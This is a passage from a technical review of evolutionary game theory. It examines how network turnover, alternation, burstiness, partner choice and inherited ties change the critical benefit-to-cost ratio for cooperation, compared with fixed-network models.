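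The advantage at larger *g* seems to come largely from having fewer neighbours at a time. The fixed network links each person to everyone they met over several days, while a snapshot includes only the people they met in a few hours. The same pattern appears in artificial networks where a random fraction *p* of the ties is active in each snapshot. If everyone has ten ties and *p* is 0.3, a person plays with three others at a time on average. As *p* increases, the snapshots become more like the fixed network and the gap in cooperation narrows. In the real recordings, 24-hour snapshots are not the best for cooperation. The preprint of *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* attributes this to dense, slowly changing snapshots, which let defectors exploit cooperators.

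To compare recordings, the paper defines temporality as the average share of ties that differ between consecutive snapshots, out of all ties present in either. It is zero for a fixed network and one if no tie carries over. It equals one minus the overlap that Saramäki and colleagues calculated for students' phone contacts, so their overlap of 0.22 corresponds to a temporality of 0.78. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values, where snapshots changed enough to stay sparse but not so much that clusters fell apart.

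These results provide little evidence about ties that last for years, because the recordings cover only days and the snapshots differ in who is in contact. The time scales are also hard to match with real behaviour. The simulations include *g* = 5,000, and with one-hour snapshots everyone would then reconsider more than once a second. The results are better evidence against combining all contacts into a single fixed network than against treating lasting ties as fixed.

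Fixing the network can also reverse a comparison between two populations. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether unequal numbers of ties help or hinder a single cooperator in taking over. On fixed networks they hinder it, since the critical ratio is higher with hubs than when everyone has the same number of ties. When only 30 per cent of the ties were active at a time, networks with hubs had the lower critical ratio. Fixation is faster within a snapshot that has hubs, so the population gets closer to it before the network changes. The advantage of hubs shrank as snapshots lasted longer, and with 70 per cent of ties active the networks without hubs again had the lower critical ratio. Li and colleagues found the same dependence on how many ties were active at a time in contacts recorded at a conference,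 a hospital, a school and an office.

### Networks that alternate

Su and colleagues worked out the critical ratio exactly for a model in which the whole population switches between networks at random moments. Their condition holds under weak selection for any number of networks and any fixed switching probabilities, provided that switching does not depend on strategies.

The derivation extends the ancestry method. The walks that trace two strategies back in time move on whichever network was in place at the time, so the meeting time of a pair depends on the current network as well as on the pair. Individuals also differ in reproductive value, the chance that a strategy starting with them will eventually take over if the game has no effect. In a fixed network this is proportional to an individual's number of ties, but when the network changes, someone with few ties today may have many tomorrow,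 so the condition uses each individual's reproductive value in the next network. Selection favours cooperation if, with this weighting, a cooperator does better than a rival for the same place. With 100 individuals and two possible networks, there are 9,900 meeting times to solve for, twice as many as with one network.

The main example has two networks, each consisting of two communities joined by a single tie. One community is a star and the other is complete, meaning everyone in it has a tie to everyone else. At each switch, the star becomes complete and the complete community becomes a star. The measure *t* is the average number of times each individual updates before a switch.

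If either network is fixed, selection can favour cooperation only in populations smaller than 17, and then only if the benefit is large compared with the cost. In larger populations the critical ratio is negative, about −*N*/2, so selection favours spite (paying a cost to harm a partner). If the networks alternate with *t* = 1, selection favours cooperation in a large population when the benefit is more than 7 times the cost.

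On a fixed network, cooperators quickly take over the star and then get stuck, because the individual who connects the star to the complete community helps many defectors there. Eventually a defector reaches the star's hub, and defection spreads through the star as well. When the network switches, the star full of cooperators becomes a complete community, where defectors gain only slowly. The formerly complete community becomes a star, where its few cooperators spread quickly. Cooperation therefore gains more in one community than it loses in the other. The effect is strongest when the communities are equal in size. If 70 per cent of the population is in one of them, the formula gives a critical ratio of about 8.6 instead of 7.

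The benefit declines steadily as switches become rarer. For very large populations with communities of equal size, the critical ratio is

(*t*³ + 10*t*² + 26*t* + 19) / (*t*² + 4*t* + 3),

which is 7 for *t* = 1, about 16 for *t* = 10 and 106 for *t* = 100. When *t* is comparable to the population size, a different formula applies, with *x* = *t*/*N*:

critical *b*/*c* ≈ *N* × *x*(*x* + 1) / (1 + 2*x* − 2*x*²).

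Ancestry explains why long periods on one network are bad for cooperation. If we trace a strategy's lineage backwards in time, it leaves the star for the complete community about once every *N* updates per individual. It almost never returns, since only one person in the complete community has a tie to the star. On a fixed network, nearly all strategies therefore descend from the complete community, where cooperators help their own rivals. A switch turns that community into a star, so the lineages are in a star again. The share of ancestry that lies in the star is 1/(2 + *x*), which is a half if switches are frequent, a third if *t* equals *N*, and zero if the network never switches.

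Su and colleagues state that the alternating network behaves like a fixed one once *t* exceeds (√2 + 1)*N*, or 241 updates in a population of 100. Their formula gives a smaller threshold, because its denominator reaches zero at *t* = (1 + √3)*N*/2, about 1.37*N* or 137 updates. Recalculating it from the ancestry shares gives the same number. This threshold is close to the fixation standard of about 150 updates for 100 individuals with four neighbours each.

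If the opening example's 120 updates were the average time between switches in a population of 100, they would be just short of 137, and the formula would put the critical ratio at about 500. Cooperation would then be possible in principle but not in practice. A fixed network would give almost the right answer here, but it would be badly wrong if there were only a few updates per switch.

The example is extreme, but Su and colleagues found the same effect in other networks. In networks of 1,200 individuals divided into eight communities, four of them stars and four complete networks, alternation lowered the critical ratio from 188.1 to 3.49. Alternation also helped cooperation when the communities were random networks of different density, and when the population switched among three networks. The effect was weaker when only a small part of the network changed. Under birth–death updating,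 alternation made spite harder to evolve but did not make the critical ratio positive.

In alternation, the same networks and ties return repeatedly, and half the population has to lose most of its ties while the other half gains them. Su and colleagues suggest two-shift working schedules and online communities in different time zones as real cases. The turnover that most people have in mind when they say social networks change is a slow replacement of old friends by new ones, with everyone keeping about the same number, and it would not produce the effect.

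Alternating between two networks without communities, whether both were random or both had hubs, made cooperation harder than it was on either network alone, because the switches broke up clusters. This agrees with the calculation for random turnover and with Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations.

### Change that comes in bursts

Real contacts are bursty, with short periods of intense activity between long lulls. Models give conflicting results on whether burstiness helps or hinders cooperation, partly because researchers use the term for different things.

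In the recorded contacts, each person has their own bursts of activity. *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* reports simulations on four recordings in which the partners and times of contacts were shuffled at random, which removes the bursts. Cooperation rose in all four. Bursts make it harder for cooperators to gather and support one another, because people who are active at different times rarely overlap.

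Su and colleagues studied bursts in the network as a whole, which they call spatial burstiness, using networks of 100 individuals without communities. In one set of calculations, they split a network's ties into two parts and alternated between them, with each individual updating once on average before a switch. When one part contained nearly all the ties and the other very few, the critical ratio was about twice as high as with an even split. When ties became plentiful, many defectors entered the clusters of cooperators that had formed while ties were scarce.

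They also kept the split even and varied the time between switches without changing the average. They call this variation temporal burstiness. Strong variation lowered the critical ratio by about 20 per cent, because cooperators built up large clusters during the quiet periods and this outweighed the damage during the busy ones. An average tie lifetime can therefore overstate how much turnover harms cooperation if ties change mostly in short upheavals separated by long calm periods.

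*Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a permanent network in which each tie switches independently between active and dormant. Only active ties carry help or allow copying, so an individual with no active tie keeps its strategy. The active periods vary widely in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones. In the setting with the longest dormant periods, an individual with two ties has no active tie about 18 per cent of the time.

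Zeng and colleagues simulated networks of 100 individuals with four, six or eight ties each. On fixed networks the critical ratios would be 4.26, 6.68 and 9.33. Switching ties on and off lowered all three, most of all with eight ties and long dormant periods. Some of this reduction is expected because individuals have fewer partners at a time, but the average number of active ties did not predict the new critical ratio. The study varied how long ties stay dormant but did not compare the effects of bursty and regular switching on cooperation, so the benefit may come from dormancy and not from bursts. Zeng and colleagues could not calculate the ratio from Su and colleagues' condition, because it requires the probability of moving between every two possible states of the network, and a network with 200 ties that each switch on and off has 2²⁰⁰ states.

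Because dormant ties become active again with the same partner, this model describes contacts within lasting relationships. A fixed network of these relationships would include the right pairs but overstate how many partners each individual interacts with at once.

### Which way the error goes

Treating a changing network as fixed can therefore make cooperation look either easier or harder to evolve than it is. Which of these happens depends on how the changes affect an individual's neighbourhood and on which fixed network is used in place of the changing one.

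If ties turn over at random while everyone keeps about the same number of them, a fixed network overstates the prospects for cooperation. The error is small if ties last for tens of updates and selection is weak, and larger if cooperation depends on hubs that keep their neighbours. A fixed network that combines contacts from different periods usually understates the prospects, because it gives everyone too many partners. A fixed network can also understate them where dense communities become sparse and sparse ones become dense, because it keeps some individuals in a dense community permanently.

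The effect also depends on which ties change, since individuals may help along one set of ties and copy along another. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, when both sets changed together, frequent switching could raise the critical ratio or rule out cooperation altogether. When only the copying ties changed, switching did not hinder cooperation, even when it happened every ten rounds. One individual updates per round in this model, so in a population of 50 only about a fifth would update between switches. With longer intervals, changing the copying ties lowered the critical ratio below that of the fixed network.

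The paper explains this with a quantity called reciprocity intensity, *R*, which measures how far helping and copying occur between the same pairs. In large populations its formula for the critical ratio is approximately 1/*R*. On a fixed network where everyone has *k* ties and uses them for both helping and copying, *R* is 1/*k*, which again gives *b*/*c* > *k*. Having fewer copying ties does not change *R* as long as everyone has the same number. On a grid where each individual helped eight neighbours, the critical ratio was 20.44 whether individuals could copy all eight of them, six or four. The ratio fell when some individuals had many copying ties and others few. Random subsets of ties are uneven in this way, so sparse snapshots favour cooperation even if the helping network never changes.

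The order of changes can matter as well. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, derived a condition for cooperation under any sequence of interactions and found that cooperation does best if hubs take part late in the sequence. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* shows that network growth can also favour cooperation, even though nobody chooses partners. Cooperators can take over a population while it is small and then hold together as a cluster when defectors join. A fixed network drawn from the final population would miss this, because a single cooperator would have to start in the population at its full size.

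In the opening example, where ties last 120 updates, the calculated error is less than 1 per cent if turnover is random and everyone always has four neighbours. The error could be much larger, even with ties lasting as long, if the population's communities had grown or changed density over those ten years.

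## Theory: individuals who choose their partners

Random turnover does little harm to cooperation if ties last for tens of updates. But when individuals leave defectors sooner than they leave cooperators, changes in the network consistently favor cooperators, and small changes can add up over the time a strategy takes to spread.

### Active linking

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, call their version of this process active linking. Cooperators seek ties with propensity α*C* and defectors with propensity α*D*. A missing tie between any two individuals in the population forms at a rate equal to the product of their propensities, and an existing tie breaks at a rate γ that depends on both individuals' strategies.

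| Pair | Missing tie forms at rate | Existing tie breaks at rate | Share of time with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | α*C*² | γ*CC* | φ*CC* = α*C*² / (α*C*² + γ*CC*) |
| Cooperator and defector | α*C*α*D* | γ*CD* | φ*CD* = α*C*α*D* / (α*C*α*D* + γ*CD*) |
| Two defectors | α*D*² | γ*DD* | φ*DD* = α*D*² / (α*D*² + γ*DD*) |

If ties adjust much faster than strategies, these shares settle before anyone changes strategy. A player's payoff from each kind of partner is then the usual payoff multiplied by the share of time the two have a tie. Strategies evolve as if everyone met everyone in a game with these adjusted payoffs.

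Suppose that *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, that two cooperators have a tie 90 per cent of the time, and that a cooperator and a defector have one 30 per cent of the time. The payoffs to the player on the left become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 |
| Player defects | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0 |

A player who met a cooperator in the original game earned 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, but now earns 0.9 by cooperating and only 0.6 by defecting. Defecting is still better against a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a coordination game, in which the best choice is whatever most others are doing. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, cooperators do better when 0.9*x* − 0.3(1 − *x*) is more than 0.6*x*, which happens when *x* is above one half, and they die out when it is below one half.

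Pacheco and colleagues summarise the effect of linking in one number, *r* = (φ*CC* − φ*CD*)/φ*CC*, and show that the game becomes a coordination game if *r* > *c*/*b*. In the example, *r* is two thirds and *c*/*b* is one half. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with *r* in place of relatedness.

This result is weaker than those for fixed networks, which concern a single cooperator among defectors, because a coordination game protects cooperation only once it is common. By a standard result, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a large population under weak selection exceeds 1/*N* only if the tipping point is below one third. With the same ties, that requires *b*/*c* above 2.5. Even so, a fixed network would give a badly wrong answer here. In a population of 100 with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has about 59 ties at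 a time. On a fixed network where everyone has that many ties, selection does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

The example also needs a large difference in how long ties last. If cooperators and defectors are equally keen to form ties, shares of 90 and 30 per cent mean that cooperators' ties to each other last 21 times as long as mixed ties. Smaller differences help much less, as the formula for *r* shows when two cooperators still have a tie 90 per cent of the time:

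| Lifetime of cooperators' ties ÷ lifetime of mixed ties | Share of time a mixed pair has a tie | *b*/*c* above which common cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 11 |
| 5 | 64% | 3.5 |
| 11 | 45% | 2 |
| 21 | 30% | 1.5 |

The top row corresponds to a case that Pacheco and colleagues considered, in which a tie's lifetime is proportional to the average payoff of the two partners. Doubling the lifetime has little effect because broken ties re-form so quickly that a defector is seldom without partners. If ties formed more slowly, so that two cooperators were connected only half the time, the required ratio would fall from 11 to 3.

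Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, kept the total number of ties constant, which makes them scarce. In their model a randomly chosen tie breaks with a probability that depends on its type, and one of the two former partners then links to a random stranger. When ties change much faster than strategies, cooperation is stable if mixed ties are more fragile than ties between cooperators by a margin that grows with the temptation to defect. For the donation game, the same reasoning implies that mixed ties must break *b*/(*b* − *c*) times as often as ties between cooperators. With *b*/*c* = 2, that is twice as often, compared with eleven times in the table above. The two models agree if ties in active linking are very rare, so most of the difference comes from how easily a defector who loses a partner finds a new one.

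Wu and colleagues also found that cooperation does better when ties between defectors break easily, even though defectors then spend more time looking for cooperators to exploit. They attribute the benefit to the unequal numbers of ties this switching produces. Their simulations matched the rule when strategy updates were rare and selection was strong. Under weak selection, cooperation sometimes reached high levels where the rule predicted it could not.

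Some of the cooperators' advantage in active linking comes from having more ties, since payoffs add up over partners. If defectors in the worked example also have ties to each other 30 per cent of the time and half the population cooperates, three quarters of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with half of a defector's. If each player's payoff were averaged over its partners, cooperators would then do better only if *b*/*c* were above 4, not 2. *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma on dynamic networks* (Yoshino and Masuda, 2010) found that cooperation can still evolve under active linking when payoffs are normalised in this way. *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*, a review of active linking, concludes that cooperation generally increases when individuals can respond to bad partners in more ways.

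### From fast ties to fixed ones

In active linking, the fixed network is the opposite extreme, where strategies spread before any tie changes. Pacheco and colleagues call the time scale of strategy updating *T*s and that of linking *T*a. If *T*s/*T*a is large, the rescaled payoffs apply and the starting network doesn't matter. If the ratio is close to zero, only the starting network matters, and the results for fixed networks apply.

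Simulations covered the range between fast and very slow linking, with 100 individuals, half of them cooperators, all tied to one another at the start. The benefit was twice the cost, and ties between cooperators lasted eight times as long as ties between a cooperator and a defector. Under the rescaled payoffs, cooperation wins if a little over a third of the population cooperates. Nearly every run ended in full cooperation when linking was fast, but none did when it was very slow, because defectors always get higher payoffs than cooperators if everyone has a tie to everyone else.

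The change from one outcome to the other happened when *T*s/*T*a was between about 0.01 and 0.1, or one round of linking for every 10 to 100 rounds of strategy updating. The exact range depended on the strength of selection. This surprised Pacheco and colleagues, who had expected the formula for fast linking to fail much sooner as linking slowed. Ties could change ten times more slowly than strategies, and the population would still behave much as if ties changed instantly. A fixed network was a good approximation only at ratios below about 0.01.

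The simulations provide less evidence about sparse networks. Cooperation could not succeed on the fixed network in this test, so any useful amount of partner choice was certain to look like an improvement.

### The critical value of *W*

Santos and colleagues started with a sparse network of 1,000 individuals, half of them cooperators. Each individual had the same number of ties, 30 in the main simulations. Each step of the simulation was either a strategy update, with probability 1/(1 + *W*), or a review of one tie. *W*, their ratio of time scales, is therefore the average number of reviews per strategy update.

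In a strategy update, an individual compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy it. In a review, each partner is content if the other cooperates and wants to leave if the other defects. If only one wants to leave, the partner with the higher payoff is more likely to decide whether the tie ends. If both want to leave, one of them does. Whoever leaves forms a new tie with one of the former partner's neighbours, so the number of ties never changes. Defectors can use this rule too, and they want to leave partners who defect just as much as cooperators do.

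When *b*/*c* was 2 and each individual had 30 ties, defectors won at small *W*, but cooperators took over completely once *W* rose above about 4. Under the rule for fixed networks, cooperation would require a *b*/*c* above 30.

*W* counts reviews of single ties, and there are many more ties than individuals, so a critical value of 4 does not require ties to change faster than strategies. With *z* ties per individual, each tie comes up for review every *z*/(2*W*) updates per individual, or every 3.75 updates for *z* = 30 and *W* = 4. Selection was weak in these simulations, so a cooperator who wanted to leave a defector succeeded about half the time, and ties between the two lasted seven or eight updates unless one of them changed strategy first. The same conversion refines the earlier rough match between *W* and relative tie lifetime. Reviewing each tie every 120 updates corresponds to a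 *W* of 1/60 with four ties per person and 1/8 with thirty.

The critical *W* rose with the number of ties, which Santos and colleagues varied from 10 to 40. This is partly because twice as many ties need twice as many reviews for each to be reviewed as often. The critical *W* also rose with the strength of selection, because defectors then spread faster and cooperators have less time to get away from them.

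Greater temptation had a similar effect. Santos and colleagues scaled payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave 1 and exploiting a cooperator gave *T*, which makes *b*/*c* equal to *T*/(*T* − 1). With *W* fixed at 2, the population went from full cooperation to full defection as *T* rose from 1 towards 2 and *b*/*c* fell towards 2. With faster responses, this change happened at higher values of *T*.

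Partner choice also changed the shape of the network. Everyone began with the same number of ties, but the numbers became unequal whenever *W* was above zero. The largest hubs appeared near the critical value, where a few surviving cooperators attracted many ties. A researcher who measured the network at that point and treated it as fixed might credit the hubs with the success of cooperation, although the hubs formed because cooperators were popular.

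The network can also break up. Lee, Malik and Mucha (2017), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, studied a model in which cooperators drop defectors and link to random others, and changes stop once no cooperator is linked to a defector. The population ends as one group of cooperators and another of defectors, with no ties between them. This cannot happen on a connected fixed network, where some cooperators and defectors are always linked while both strategies remain, and copying continues until one strategy has taken over. The standard question for fixed networks, which strategy reaches fixation, may therefore have no answer when individuals can drop ties.

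### How readily individuals leave

Santos and colleagues gave everyone the same readiness to drop a bad partner. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, let it vary between individuals from 0 (never leaving) to 1 (leaving at every opportunity). The population again had 1,000 individuals with 30 ties each.

Van Segbroeck and colleagues first fixed how willing each strategy was to leave partners, with *W* = 2.5. Cooperation did better when defectors were slow to leave, but worse when cooperators were. Even when only defectors ever left, cooperation did better than on a fixed network. The researchers attribute this to the hubs that form as defectors keep searching for new partners.

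They then let willingness evolve, so that anyone who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its willingness. Among cooperators, swift responses spread only where the contest with defectors was close, at *T* between 1.8 and 2.1 (a *b*/*c* of about 2.25 to 1.9). At lower *T*, cooperators won so quickly that they had little left to respond to. Defectors evolved to be swifter than cooperators, because two defectors are never content with each other and a defector always has a reason to look for other partners.

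Once cooperators have won, everyone is content with their partners and ties stop changing. So field records of ties that last for decades do not by themselves justify a fixed-network model. The ties may last because nobody is defecting, and nobody may be defecting because partners would leave. Average turnover in a cooperative population therefore does not show how quickly ties would change in response to a defector, which is what *W* measures.

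Van Segbroeck and colleagues conclude that loyalty, meaning keeping ties whatever happens, is a disadvantage to both the individual and the group. But in their model, individuals lose nothing by leaving, and a new partner is immediately worth as much as an old one. In species where trust takes time to build, leaving would be less attractive than in the model.

### Partner choice and the number of partners

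These models start with many cooperators. Kun, Boza and Scheuring asked in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* whether partner choice helps a single cooperator take over. They used death–birth updating and weak selection on networks with hubs, mostly of 100 individuals. At each update they picked an individual at random and gave each of its ties a 5 per cent chance of changing. The chance was higher, up to 95 per cent, if the individual was a cooperator and the partner a defector. Each change was an edge swap, which breaks two ties, so an ordinary tie lasted only about five updates per individual. Kun and colleagues defend this rate of change by pointing to associations in dolphins and bats that last a good part of an animal's life.

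When cooperators were no more likely to leave defectors than anyone else, this turnover made a cooperator's chances worse than on a fixed network, as the calculation for random turnover suggests. When cooperators were much more likely to leave defectors, a cooperator's chances were better than on a fixed network, and could exceed 1/*N* in cases where they did not on a fixed network.

Kun and colleagues compared three ways of finding a new partner:

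- Random choice: the cooperator links to a random individual, who drops one of its own ties at random.
- Get rid of defectors: the new partner drops a defector if it has one.
- A friend of my friend is my friend: the cooperator links to a neighbour of one of its cooperating neighbours, and the new partner drops a defector if it has one.

The last two rules helped cooperation more than random choice did, because they make a cooperator more likely to end up with another cooperator. When Kun and colleagues let defectors avoid each other too, random choice no longer helped, but the other two rules still did.

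The "medium sized associations" of the title are medium numbers of partners, not ties of medium length. A cooperator's chance of taking over was highest when individuals had about 14 to 18 ties. With few ties, a single defector can break up a cluster of cooperators, while with many, cooperators lose little by cutting ties to a defector but clusters are harder to form. The simulations set *b* equal to the average number of ties, or to twice that number, with *c* = 1. The benefit therefore grew with the number of partners, so the optimum does not imply that 14 to 18 partners are best for a given benefit. Kun and colleagues find the match with animal societies suggestive, but the numbers they list range from about 2 in killer whales to 28 in one group of sticklebacks.

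### Imitation when ties respond at once

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, returned to the case where ties adjust much faster than strategies, this time giving each individual a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Individuals move towards the levels of their neighbours, especially those who earn more. The strength of a tie settles at the average of the two partners' levels, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, 0 between two full defectors, and one half between a full cooperator and a full defector.

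Their central result is a threshold at *b* = 3*c*. Suppose that everyone cooperates at the level *m* and one individual raises its level by a small amount *d*. Its ties become stronger by *d*/2, and each unit of strength is worth (*b* − *c*)*m*, so it gains (*b* − *c*)*md*/2 per partner. The extra help costs *cmd* per partner. The gain exceeds this cost if *b* > 3*c*, regardless of the number of partners. On a fixed network where everyone has equally strong ties to everyone else, the same individual would bear the cost and gain nothing, however large *b* is.

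Russell and colleagues then considered a population that starts with some full cooperators and some full defectors. They proved that the average level of cooperation never falls if *b* is at least 3*c* and the starting share of cooperators lies between *c*/(*b* − *c*) and 1 − *c*/(*b* − *c*). For *b* = 5*c*, that range is a quarter to three quarters. Within these limits, the final level approaches full cooperation as selection becomes stronger.

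Cooperation increases even if payoffs have no effect on who copies whom. The share of cooperators then settles at √(*w*(1 + *w*)/2), where *w* is the starting share. Starting from one half, it ends at 0.61, whereas on the fixed complete network it would stay at 0.5. Cooperators do better because they have stronger ties, so others meet them more often and copy them more. A fixed network with equal ties doesn't give them this advantage.

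Without random variation, everyone converges on one level of cooperation within the starting range. When Russell and colleagues added noise to the strategies, populations on the fast network drifted towards more cooperation and, when *b* was at least 3*c*, settled at around 0.8. On the complete fixed network, noise caused defection to spread. Their proof that a stable distribution exists requires noise with a variance above 4, which is very large for strategies that run from 0 to 1. The simulations used 0.01, so the cooperative outcomes at realistic noise come from simulation rather than proof.

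Russell and colleagues describe the fast network and the fixed complete network as two limits of one model, reached by letting the time scale of the ties go to zero or to infinity. They did not analyse speeds in between. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2023), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, had already simulated intermediate speeds with the same kind of linking, in populations of 20 with *b*/*c* = 2. At each step, they drew a random pair and chose one of the two at random. That individual formed a tie if the other cooperated and dropped any existing tie if the other defected. Individuals copied a partner only if the partner had earned more.

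Most starting networks led to mass defection when the ratio of the strategy time scale to the network time scale was below 10, while some cooperation survived above 10. A ratio of 10 here means that each pair gets about ten chances to change its tie between rounds of strategy updating. When the cooperators started as a tight group with no ties to defectors, cooperation instead did well if strategies changed fast, because the group converted defectors as they arrived. It was lowest at intermediate speeds, where defectors attached themselves to the group faster than it could convert them. A fixed-network model can therefore also overestimate cooperation when individuals choose their partners.

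In laboratory experiments, people could change between 0 and 30 per cent of their ties per round, which Bara and colleagues place at ratios of 0 to 0.3 on the same scale. These ratios are far below 10, yet people cooperated more when they could change more ties. People probably respond to the prospect of losing a partner, which individuals who only copy successful others cannot do.

### How small *W* has to be

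Partner choice lets cooperators end up together without having copied one another, and lets them collect more ties than defectors. A fixed network leaves out both advantages. Models that use one therefore underestimate the chances of cooperation, except in cases such as the tight group, where newcomers exploit the cooperators' popularity.

The simulations disagree on how fast this must happen to matter, although all three described here used *b*/*c* = 2. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, one round of linking for every 10 rounds of strategy updating was nearly as good as instant linking. In Santos and colleagues' model, each tie had to come up for review about once every four updates, and in Bara and colleagues' model, about ten times per update. The models differ in how many ties an individual can have, where new partners come from and how strongly payoffs affect copying, so none of these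 numbers will carry over to a real population.

One can still give a safe value of *W*, because partner choice cannot matter if hardly any ties come up for review while a strategy spreads. Under weak selection, the spread takes about *N*(*k* − 1)/(*k* − 2) updates per individual, and a tie comes up for review every *k*/(2*W*) updates. These times are equal when *W* is about 0.013 for 100 individuals with four ties each, and about 0.014 for 1,000 individuals with thirty. At these values each tie is reviewed once on average during the spread, so *W* should be several times smaller, a few thousandths at most. For 1,000 individuals with four ties, it should be about ten times smaller than that.

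This condition is much stricter than the one for random turnover, and often stricter than necessary. Where *b*/*c* is far below the critical ratio, as in Santos and colleagues' simulations, the fixed network correctly predicts defection until *W* comes close to its critical value. The approximation is most likely to fail under weak selection, which the rule *b*/*c* > *k* assumes, because strategies then spread slowly and ties have a long time to adjust.

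In the opening example, with ties that last 10 years and monthly updates, random turnover barely changed the critical ratio. Suppose instead that people keep their ties to cooperators indefinitely and end their ties to defectors after 10 years on average. In a group of 100, a strategy takes about 12.5 years to spread, and by then people would have dropped about 70 per cent of their ties to anyone who defected throughout. A fixed network would no longer be a safe approximation, even though the ties that ended lasted just as long as in the opening example.

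## Theory: births, deaths and inherited ties

A fixed network is a very good approximation of lifelong friendships when people reconsider the habit being studied every month. It is less suitable when a strategy passes only from parent to offspring, because each death that makes room for an offspring with a different strategy also removes a member of the network and all its ties. The strategies and the network therefore change at the same pace.

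Longer lives don't make a fixed network a better approximation. Doubling the lifespan doubles both the duration of a tie and the time between updates, so the relative tie lifetime stays at the one half calculated earlier. Even if everyone died at the same age and made friends only with others born in the same year, the ratio could not exceed one. Lifelong ties give partners plenty of time to help each other, but unless newcomers take over the ties of the dead, they end too soon for clusters of cooperators to build up, let alone for a strategy to reach fixation.

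### Taking a dead individual's place

Fixed-network models assume that a newborn inherits all the ties of the individual it replaces. In the death–birth equations of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a cooperator's offspring that replaces a dead defector with three cooperating neighbours adds three pairs of neighbouring cooperators, because it is tied to each of those neighbours from the start. *Evolutionary stable strategies in networked games* (2015) states the assumption explicitly, saying that the newcomer "would still have the same neighbours" as its predecessor. The same paper recommends death–birth updating for biological strategies that are fixed for life, and imitation for social ones that spread within a lifetime. Death–birth updating is thus the usual choice for lifelong strategies, for which a fixed network is hardest to justify.

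On a fixed network, a newborn gets its strategy from its parent but its ties from the individual it replaces. Suppose that A has ties to B, C, D and E, and that B has ties to A, F, G and H. If B dies and A's offspring replaces it, the offspring has ties to A, F, G and H, although its parent may never have met the last three. If the offspring had joined its parent's circle instead, it would have ties to A, C, D and E, and F, G and H would each have lost a partner.

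Territories come closest to the fixed network. If B's territory borders those of A, F, G and H, whoever replaces B has the same four neighbours, because the land determines them. For the approximation to hold, offspring must also settle close to their parents. If they scatter over the whole population, the map of territories stays the same, but relatives no longer live side by side and clusters of cooperators do not form.

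Matrilines, the family lines of mothers and daughters in which many mammals live, are a less clear case. In many primates and in spotted hyenas, offspring inherit a position in the dominance hierarchy (Strauss 2023, *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics*). A daughter who takes over her dead mother's position and ties leaves the network unchanged, but she also has her mother's strategy, so the replacement doesn't spread cooperation or defection. A strategy spreads only if some families leave more daughters than others, and the extra daughters need places that belonged to other families or did not exist before. Inheritance from mother to daughter therefore keeps the network most stable in the replacements that contribute least to the spread of a strategy.

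Newcomers take over existing ties in some species, but few or none in others. Shizuka and Johnson (2019) review the evidence in *How demographic processes shape animal social networks*. Young female African elephants form ties with their mothers' associates, but young female vervet monkeys associate more with their own age group, and their mothers' grooming partners do not predict theirs. Immigrant male hyenas tend to associate with other immigrants. Survivors may also replace lost ties themselves, leaving no gap for a newcomer to fill. When researchers temporarily removed great tits from a wild population, birds that had lost close associates strengthened their other ties and formed new ones.

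### Inheriting a parent's associates

Ilany and Akçay (2016), in *Social inheritance can explain the structure of animal social networks*, modelled a group in which newcomers get part of their parent's circle, a process they call social inheritance. At each step, one random individual dies and another gives birth. The newborn forms ties as follows:

- It always forms a tie with its parent. (The model also allows a lower probability, for species such as some insects whose young may never meet their mothers.)
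- It forms a tie with each of its parent's associates with probability *p*n.
- It forms a tie with each other member of the group with probability *p*r.

Newborns need no introductions for this to happen. They only have to spend time near their mothers, and so near their mothers' associates.

Ilany and Akçay simulated 10,000 networks for each of four species to estimate which values of *p*n and *p*r gave the numbers of ties per animal and the clustering observed in recorded networks. Simulations with these values also matched how strongly each observed network divided into subgroups. A version in which newborns copied the ties of both parents could not fit the data, because its networks had too little clustering.

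With the values fitted to spotted hyenas, *p*n = 0.85 and *p*r = 0.017, a newborn inherits most of its mother's ties. Suppose one member of a group of 100 dies and a mother with ten living associates gives birth. On average, the newborn forms ties with its mother, 8.5 of her ten associates and about 1.5 of the other 88 animals, which makes 11 ties. The newborn's own daughter would inherit ties to about 7.2 of those ten associates, and the next generation to about 6.1.

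That count is optimistic because the associates also die. It is better to follow a tie between two family lines in which each animal leaves one daughter. The tie survives each replacement with probability *p*n, and there are two replacements per generation, one at each end. If we treat it as the same tie as long as successors inherit it, its relative lifetime is 1/(2(1 − *p*n)).

| Species | *p*n | *p*r | Ties left after one generation | Ties left after five generations | Relative tie lifetime |
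|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted hyena | 0.85 | 0.017 | 72% | 20% | 3.3 |
| Rock hyrax | 0.75 | 0.007 | 56% | 6% | 2.0 |
| Sleepy lizard | 0.51 | 0.007 | 26% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 0.50 | 0.028 | 25% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Fixed network | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | unlimited |

Without inheritance, ties would last half an update per individual, as before. Hyena ties last about as long as clusters take to build up, but dolphin ties do not last that long. Ties would need a *p*n of 0.95 to last ten updates per individual, and 0.997 to last the 150 updates of the fixation standard.

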